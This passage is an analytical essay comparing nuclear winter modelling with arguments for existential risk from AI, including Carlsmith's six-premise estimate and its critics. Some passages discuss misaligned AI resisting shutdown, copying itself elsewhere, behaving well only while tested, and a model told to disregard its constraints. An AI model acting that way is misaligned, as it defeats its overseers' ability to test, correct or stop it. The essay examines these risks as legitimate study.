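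An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters for policy. Suppose the country can at first absorb a shock of size 100, incidents like these reduce that capacity by 5 points a year, and repairs restore 2. After 14 years its capacity has fallen to 58, and a blackout of size 60, which it could once have survived, would now overwhelm it. If repairs restored 4 points a year, its capacity would take about 40 years to fall that low, so training engineers and securing the alert system would delay the danger by decades. In the decisive case, the shock might be of size 1,000, which would overwhelm the country whether its capacity was 58 or 100, so only preventing the takeover would help.

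This is the best argument for the approach Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack recommend. People who expect one decisive blow can easily neglect repairs that would be worth making anyway, since heatwaves happen with or without AI. But the example also shows that a country could make all those repairs and still be defenceless against a misaligned system.

### A sudden start, and smoke without aims

Nuclear winter is an awkward analogy for slow damage because it begins with a war and the damage spreads for years afterward. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis nearly reverses that order, with damage building for years before the shock. Her own comparisons fit better. She likens accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor, and to the steady growth of nuclear arsenals, which raised the danger before anyone fired a missile.

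Nuclear winter also doesn't reliably prevent all-or-nothing thinking. Sagan's most famous claim about it was that there was a threshold, and he advocated getting below it. The idea of a threshold still troubles people who work on the subject. In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked experts whether it is moral for scientists to study wars too small to cause a nuclear winter, since such work might make using nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. It also asked whether any war would reliably stay that small.

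Slow harms from AI may also contribute to a sudden disaster. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could help to start one by flooding leaders with information in a crisis, speeding up escalation and amplifying their blind spots. Lin had made a similar case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), listing disinformation among the ways AI could raise the risk of escalation. If they are right, disinformation, one of the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe, could contribute to a real nuclear war, which could cause a nuclear winter.

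A more serious objection is that a misaligned AI system, unlike smoke, would have goals and might react to what people did, so planning for it as for a bad harvest would leave people badly unprepared. If governments rationed food and planted hardier crops after a nuclear war, the soot would stay up just as long as if they had done nothing. An AI system might resist being switched off, because that would defeat almost any goal it had. It could behave well while engineers tested it, or copy itself elsewhere before they cut the power.

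The objection applies even to some of the harms in the 2024 essay. A propagandist who learns how a detector spots fake videos will make better fakes. In this case the AI is only a tool for human aims, but the people using it still adapt to countermeasures.

### Using more than one analogy

Defenders of Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack can reply that no single analogy has to cover every risk from AI, and that people should choose the comparison to suit the risk. The paper's title refers to "today's" threat, and a comparison can suit disinformation even if it would be useless for a misaligned superintelligence. Hatz points out that even the nuclear analogy is "not monolithic", since different researchers compare AI with the discovery of fission, the safety of power stations and the strategy of deterrence.

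This is a good reply, but it defends a more modest proposal than the one in the essay. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack recommend nuclear winter *instead of* the thermonuclear analogy, as a more productive way to approach AI. Someone who accepts several analogies must also consider sudden catastrophe, and must still decide how much money and attention each risk deserves, which no analogy can settle.

Nuclear winter may be a better analogy for a deliberately released disease than for disinformation. Like a nuclear winter, an engineered plague would begin with a sudden, deliberate act and then spread to countries that had no part in it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026) describes an October report from a commission of the medical journal The Lancet. The commission put only two threats in its top category, those that might cause human extinction before 2100, though it considered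 both unlikely. They were famine after a nuclear war and the malicious use of AI to design a pathogen or toxin that could kill on a huge scale.

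## How a climate model's claim differs from an argument about AI

People who predict a nuclear winter and people who predict an AI catastrophe both reason through a chain of steps, and both sometimes put a number on each step and multiply. Most of the numbers in the nuclear calculation are physical quantities, such as kilograms and square kilometres, so a critic can challenge them by surveying a city or burning something in a laboratory. The numbers in the best-known AI calculation are one person's degrees of belief, which critics mostly have to dispute by argument.

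### From 250 explosions to 16 Tg of soot

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) describes a war between the two countries in 2025. Each side has 250 weapons, but India holds back 100 to deter China, some of the rest fail, and 25 hit isolated sites with little to burn, which leaves 100 explosions over Pakistani cities. Similar subtractions for Pakistan leave 150 over Indian cities. The power of the weapons is uncertain, so Toon and colleagues tried 15, 50 and 100 kilotons. They calculated that the fires would produce between 16 and 36 Tg of soot, which would cool the planet by 2 to 5°C.

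The amount of soot comes from multiplying five factors:

soot = explosions over cities × area each one burns × fuel load × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere

A rough calculation comes close to the 16 Tg of soot that Toon and colleagues found for the smallest weapons. Suppose each of the 250 explosions burns 12 square kilometres, about the area of the Hiroshima firestorm, for a total of 3,000 square kilometres. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) estimates the fuel load as 11 tonnes of burnable material per resident plus 8,000 tonnes per square kilometre. A district with 23,000 people per square kilometre would then hold 261 kilograms per square metre, and the fires would burn 783 Tg of material. If 2% of that becomes soot and all the soot rises high enough, the total is just under 16 Tg.

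Matching the published figure doesn't show that these inputs are right, because a fuel load of 160 kilograms with 3.3% turning into soot gives the same answer. The surveys behind *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* covered a few large American cities and the centres of cities such as Hamburg, so applying the rule to Lahore assumes that its residents own as much flammable material as people in those places.

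Doubling any one of the first four factors doubles the soot to 32 Tg, and halving any one cuts it to 8 Tg. The last factor is already at 100%, so it can only fall. Errors in several factors may cancel out. If each of the first four were equally likely to be twice or half its assumed value, the soot would stay between 4 and 64 Tg in 14 of the 16 combinations. It would reach 1 or 256 Tg only if all four were wrong in the same direction.

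Researchers' estimates of some of the factors differ by much more than twofold. Naval Gazing (2022), a blog critical of the nuclear winter hypothesis, points out that the fire at Nagasaki covered a quarter of the area of the one at Hiroshima, although the bombs were similar in power. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Value used above | Another published or observed value | Soot with that value | What could narrow it down |
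|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions over cities | 250 | 100, in an older India–Pakistan scenario | 6 Tg | Little, since leaders would decide in a war |
| Area each one burns | 12 km² | 3 km², as at Nagasaki | 4 Tg | Fire models, checked against two cities |
| Fuel load | 261 kg/m² | 10 kg/m², in the Los Alamos study | 0.6 Tg | Surveys of cities |
| Share of fuel that becomes soot | 2% | 2.8%, from a burning oil pool in Kuwait | 22 Tg | Test fires |
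| Share that rises high enough | 100% | 6%, in a Los Alamos firestorm simulation | 1 Tg | Plume models and large real fires |

How much soot a bomb makes depends partly on its target, an assumption that is easy to overlook and that no one can settle by studying fire. In the 2019 scenario of a South Asian war, 250 explosions of 100 kilotons make 36 Tg of soot, or 0.14 Tg each. In a larger war that Toon and colleagues considered in 2008, 4,400 explosions of the same average power make 180 Tg, or 0.04 Tg each. Each bomb in the South Asian war makes about three and a half times as much soot, presumably because it falls on a more crowded district.

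Weather would matter too. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) reports simulations in which humid, calm air and denser fuel sent smoke much higher than the Los Alamos team had found. This suggests that the same attack could have very different effects on a still day and a windy one, although the simulated fires burned something like wildland, without streets or gaps, so they don't show how a city would burn.

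The last step is to calculate how much the soot would cool the planet. In *Rapid Expansion of Nuclear Arsenals by Pakistan and India*, Bardeen, Robock and colleagues used the Community Earth System Model, which climate scientists also use to study global warming. Between 16 and 36 Tg, the cooling grows roughly in proportion to the amount of soot. But another study found that 150 Tg would cool the planet by only 7 to 8°C, so an error in the soot estimate matters less once the sky is already dark.

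### Six probabilities that make 5%

The closest equivalent for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how likely it was that misaligned AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

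The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
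| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought he should add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit the premises. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say in his note which premises he had changed, but raising the first five by no more than 11 points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to reach 10%. It would be hard to say what evidence justified 46% rather than 40%.

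Carlsmith reported that his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah chose his own numbers for the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%.

How a person divides up the question can also bias the answer. A forecaster who hesitates to say 95% about anything will get a lower product simply by adding premises. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had chosen the numbers to be consistent. A forecaster could instead list what must go right. If survival needed six separate successes, each 90% likely, the chance of disaster would be 47%.

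In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects to using the average. He puts the risk at about 1.6% and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is under 3%. When several uncertain probabilities are multiplied together, a few very bad combinations can pull the average well above the typical result. For example, if there is a two-thirds chance that the true risk is 1% and a one-third chance that it is 13%, the average is 5%, though the risk is probably 1%. This is a good point about how to describe the risk, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should still use the average, because the 13% case accounts for most of the expected deaths.

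Later versions of the argument keep the steps but often don't multiply their probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can look for evidence about, such as that an AI system knows it is in training. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hardly uses a chain of steps. In September 2026 he told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that if escaped AIs didn't care about us, the "default outcome" would be a world we could not survive in.

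Soares reverses the structure of Carlsmith's argument, though both could rest on exactly the same evidence. Carlsmith argues that disaster requires six things to happen, so a sceptic can lower the estimated risk by doubting any of them. Soares treats disaster as the default, so a sceptic has to say what would prevent it.

The timescale has also shrunk. Carlsmith's 10% covered nearly half a century, whereas Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% for the next decade. Progress in AI may explain some of that change. Treating Carlsmith's first two premises as now certain, and keeping his other four numbers, gives 9.9%.

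### What researchers can measure

In the chain of events from nuclear war to nuclear winter, researchers can measure the fuel load and the share of fuel that becomes soot, though they have done too little of either. Much of the rest follows from known physics. Soot absorbs sunlight, warm air rises, and less light at the ground means lower temperatures, whether the smoke comes from a forest or a city. But leaders would choose the number of explosions and the targets, so estimates of both are judgements about what people would do.

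The AI argument has a different mix of measurement and guesswork. Researchers can partly measure Carlsmith's first two premises by testing what AI systems do and tracking how much companies spend on building them. In 2021 he had to guess whether developers would want systems that plan and act for themselves. Companies now sell such systems, so he could replace part of that guess with evidence.

His third premise is the hardest. Training selects for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and several goals can produce the same score. An AI trained to answer customers' questions, with people rating each answer, might end up trying to help the customers, to get high ratings, or to avoid being changed. All three goals could lead to the same polite answers during training, but they would lead to different behaviour if the system later had a chance to control the ratings.

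No accepted theory predicts which of these goals training will produce in a very capable system, or whether "goal" will be the right word for what it has. This is the largest difference between the two chains. Climate modellers who have observed a thin plume of soot can use equations to calculate what a thick one would do, though they may get some of it wrong. AI researchers have no such equations for predicting a future system's goals from observations of today's models.

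The fourth and fifth premises depend on how people respond. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to warn people first, and he thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, but he was pessimistic about countries cooperating. These are reasonable political judgements, much like a judgement about whether India would attack Pakistani cities.

The sixth premise is partly about values. If the AI systems that took over created a good future, losing control to them might not be such a disaster. Carlsmith thinks such a future is unlikely, but no experiment could show how much human control is worth.

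### Who can check the work

Other scientists could check and correct TTAPS because its inputs were explicit. By 1990 the TTAPS team was using three-dimensional models, laboratory studies and field experiments. They reported in *Climate and Smoke* that a full-scale war would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer, and some places by up to 35°C. The original paper had estimated an average drop of about 40°C on land.

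Although Los Alamos shares little of its code, replication has also traced much of the remaining disagreement to the fuel load, so both sides now know what to measure.

Nobody can replicate a degree of belief. Shah got 3% instead of 5% because he had a different opinion about the same premises, not because he had found a mistake in Carlsmith's work. If a hundred researchers filled in the six numbers, the average would summarize their opinions, and they might all have read the same books. Carlsmith worried about this, because the people he talked to most were friends and colleagues "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about AI.

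Researchers can replicate experiments on AI systems, however. They can give the same model the same task a thousand times, or change one part of its training and see whether it still cheats. This is much harder for people who study burning cities. But access to AI systems is limited, because private companies own the most capable models and choose who may examine them. For example, the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI.

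### Crichton and the multiplication of guesses

Michael Crichton, the novelist who wrote *Jurassic Park*, made the best-known complaint about calculations of this kind in *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003), a lecture at Caltech. He began with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we might hear from by multiplying the number of stars by the share that have planets, the share of those planets where life evolves, and so on. Crichton said that nobody knew most of these values, that guesses merely express prejudice, and that "an expression that can mean anything means nothing."

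He then wrote a similar formula for TTAPS, multiplying the number of warheads by their size, the flammability of the targets, how long the particles last, and several other factors. "None of the variables can be determined," he said. He did not mention AI, and his real target was the scientific consensus on global warming.

Crichton was partly right about nuclear winter. Nobody can know the targets in advance, and the range of published fuel loads is wide enough to take the example above from 16 Tg to less than 1 Tg. A calculation whose possible results range from famine to almost no harm is of little use to a government. But Crichton was wrong to say that scientists could determine none of the variables. They can weigh the contents of buildings and collect soot from test fires, and they had already done some of this before he spoke. Since these quantities can be measured, the lack of good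 measurements is a reason to make them rather than to give up.

He was also careless with the history. He repeated the harsh remarks attributed to Freeman Dyson and Victor Weisskopf and claimed that the scientists had since confirmed their views, but Dyson had told Brian Martin that the quotation was incorrect.

The complaint is more damaging to Carlsmith's calculation. A surveyor who finds 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre can show that a modeller was wrong to assume 160, but no outcome could show that 40% was the wrong probability for a single event. Crichton's sentence about an expression that can mean anything also comes uncomfortably close to describing a result that runs from 1% to 40%.

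But Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought "significant risk" was too vague to argue with, and he told readers to hold them lightly. He wasn't using the formula to discover the risk the way TTAPS used one to discover the cold. Used like this, the six premises help explain why estimates differ. Shah's 3% and Carlsmith's 5% are almost the same, but if a third person says 0.1% or 90%, readers can ask which premise accounts for the difference. Crichton's objection applies to people who quote the 5% without the premises.

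### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but human extinction by AI has none. The second is to calculate from a reliable model of how the event would happen, and no such model exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a feeling "dressed up" as a number.

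They illustrate this with a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

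We can't tell from forecasters' good records whom to believe about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

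Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among existential risks, the impact of a large asteroid. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This is close to the physics of nuclear winter. By their standards, nuclear winter should therefore fall between asteroids and AI, because scientists can calculate much of what the smoke would do but have no record of nuclear wars to estimate how often they happen.

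The usual reply is that an unknown probability isn't necessarily a low one. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many arguments of the form "we don't understand this, so we needn't worry", and they rightly object that we can prepare for some things that are hard to predict. Their response is weaker when the objection is that the disaster requires a long series of conditions and won't happen if any one of them isn't met. They answer that AI already does harm, which is true but doesn't make extinction more likely. Carlsmith has a better answer, that a catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips one of his premises.

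A government also can't avoid acting on some estimate, because it must either adopt a safety measure or not. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but the lost medicines and growth would be as bad as 10 million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would be worth adopting if the risk were above 1.2%. The AI experts' median estimate is above 1.2% and the forecasters' is below it, so whether to adopt the measure depends on which estimate the government uses.

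The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the decision depends on a number that nobody can defend. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, which is good advice for measures with few downsides. A safety measure that does harm equivalent to 10,000 deaths passes the example's test at a risk of about one in 83,000.

They go further and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader fairly asked in the comments how they could be confident of that if the probabilities are so unreliable. Their better argument is that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the limits. Sagan thought that with billions of lives at stake the burden fell on the other side, and calculating the risk will not settle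 that disagreement.

### Testing the parts of a prediction

In September 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, wanted a "chain of physical evidence" before anyone made laws. He pointed out that an AI that designed a deadly virus would still have to get it made and spread, a long series of delicate steps that would probably fail somewhere.

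Nobody can test nuclear winter as a whole either, because it is a conditional prediction, but parts of it are falsifiable. If soot in the stratosphere hadn't risen in sunlight, the theory would have been seriously weakened. It seems reasonable to ask that parts of the argument about AI be falsifiable too.

People can test some parts of the argument about AI, such as a claim that it could cause a catastrophe by a particular route. Khlaaf observes that nuclear weapons facilities are cut off from the internet, which makes it harder for an AI system to take them over. Researchers at RAND examined that route in 2025 and concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, though this might change if militaries gave it a role in the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

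Soares thinks the details don't matter. He expects a system that improves itself to find methods humans can't imagine, so ruling out particular methods doesn't reassure him. There is some sense in this, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of games that champions have won, and there is no such record for a superintelligence. If the reply to every objection is that the machine would think of a better method, Khlaaf's comparison with religion is hard to reject. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the argument that month, admitted that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

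Experiments are the best answer to Khlaaf because they test the claim about misalignment without requiring anyone to describe the end of the world. If researchers trained many capable systems and rarely saw one pursue unintended goals, Carlsmith's third premise would look much weaker. The results so far are less reassuring. They include the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's announcement in September that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints".

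A misaligned AI system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which smoke cannot do. Good behaviour in an experiment is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, and this problem will grow as the systems improve.

Forecasts about AI can also be tested if they give dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes month by month the progress its writers expected. In early 2026 they graded their own predictions for 2025 and judged that measured progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, a step they had expected 30 months after publication would take 45 months. Anyone can check their grading by comparing the scenario with what happened, but nobody can check a climate model's predicted temperatures after a hypothetical nuclear war in this way.

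The grades, however, measure how fast AI improves, which was never the claim sceptics found hardest to believe. A forecaster could be right about every benchmark and wrong about whether the machines would turn against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of technical milestones but reject forecasts of extinction, because skill at one is little evidence of skill at the other. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, has since published a more hopeful one called *AI 2040*. CNN reported that it too ends with machines in charge, at a "vague juncture" that would be difficult to grade.

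### War and ordinary development

A nuclear winter can't begin unless somebody uses nuclear weapons. In Toon and colleagues' scenario, terrorists first kill much of the Indian government. Indian tanks then cross into Pakistan, which fires ten small nuclear weapons at them there. Both sides attack military bases over the next two days, and the heaviest attacks on cities don't start until the fourth day. At each stage, a leader could have chosen not to go further. Even if the war began with a false alarm, somebody would have had to order the launch.

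The argument about AI does not require anyone to want a fight. Larsen told CNN that superintelligence is "going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it." In Carlsmith's version, companies build dangerous systems because the systems are useful, and careful companies feel pressure to keep up with careless ones. If the argument is right, people can cause the catastrophe by doing their ordinary jobs.

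To heed a warning about AI, people would therefore have to interrupt something they are already doing and mostly want to continue. It is natural for listeners to demand stronger evidence before they agree, although the danger doesn't depend on how inconvenient it is to avoid.

The contrast is less sharp over a long period. Countries that keep nuclear weapons run some risk of nuclear war every year. If that risk were 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in 50 years would be about 40%. Governments also keep the weapons as a standing policy, without making a new decision each day.

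A climate modeller can say what would follow from 250 nuclear explosions without estimating the chance of war, whereas Carlsmith's 5% covers everything from how fast the technology improves to whether governments become alarmed in time. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that this leaves no clear baseline. A forecaster can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if people do nothing, but AI won't exist unless people build it. Nor can a forecaster easily assume that companies will build powerful systems without trying to control them, because customers want products that follow instructions. Two people who both say 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

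AI development also produces new evidence about the argument for AI risk as more capable systems come into use, whereas another year without a nuclear war doesn't change how likely the theory of nuclear winter is to be true. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before any failure that costs a trillion dollars or more, which would let people learn from them while they still have control. But a misaligned system might behave well until it no longer needs to, and its behaviour until then would look like evidence that nothing is wrong.
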